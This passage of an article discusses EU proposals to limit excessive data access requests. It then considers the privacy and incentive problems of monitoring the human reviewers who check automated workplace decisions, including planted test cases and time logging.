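The member states' governments have since agreed on a narrower limit on access requests, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October. Under this text, a request could be excessive if the company can demonstrate "an abusive intention", according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The law firm's example is a person who submits many identical or very similar requests solely to harm the company.

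On that description, a single request from a dismissed worker should be safe, because wanting evidence for a legal claim is different from wanting only to cause harm. A union campaign is less certain. If 300 seasonal workers send the same template, an employer might call the requests identical and abusive, although each comes from a different person with her own record. The workers would have a good answer, but might have to give it to a regulator months after the season ended. Parliament could remove this doubt by stating that preparing a legal claim is a legitimate purpose. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported in October that Parliament can begin negotiating with the Council only after its members have agreed on their position.

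### The reviewers' privacy

Reviewers have reason to object to this logging. A system that records how many seconds they spend on each case, which documents they open and how many planted errors they miss monitors them in much the same way as Amazon's scanners monitor its warehouse workers. It would be odd to protect workers from crude performance data by collecting equally crude data on the reviewers.

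Monitoring reviewers can also make their reviews worse. If a company requires at least three minutes per case, reviewers will leave simple cases open for three minutes and have less time for difficult ones. If missed test cases reduce their bonus, they may reject every doubtful recommendation, and some will put more effort into recognising the tests than into helping the people in ordinary cases.

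A company can answer much of the privacy objection by limiting what it collects and who sees it. It can find out whether a reviewer opened the personnel file without recording her mouse movements or filming her face. An auditor can look at detailed logs for a random sample of cases and give managers only the team's results. The company should tell reviewers that it uses test cases, and agree with their representatives on what consequences the results may have. It must keep the record of each decision for as long as the affected person can contest the decision, because deleting the record earlier would protect the reviewer's privacy but make the decision harder to challenge.

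When a reviewer misses a planted error, Mantzios recommends that the company examine the screen before ordering more training, because the screen's design may have led her to miss it. He has an interest in this conclusion, since he runs a consultancy that advises on such designs, but the advice is sensible because a company can change a screen or a workload for everybody at once. PPC Land reports that several respondents in the Dutch consultation similarly warned against holding individual reviewers accountable for errors that result from the organisation's choices.

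Team results don't protect every reviewer from being identified, however. If one of five reviewers catches only three out of ten errors while the others catch eight, someone has to identify her to help her and to recheck her past decisions. The warehouse operator has only one manager reviewing its seasonal workers, so any figure on the quality of its reviews describes her work.
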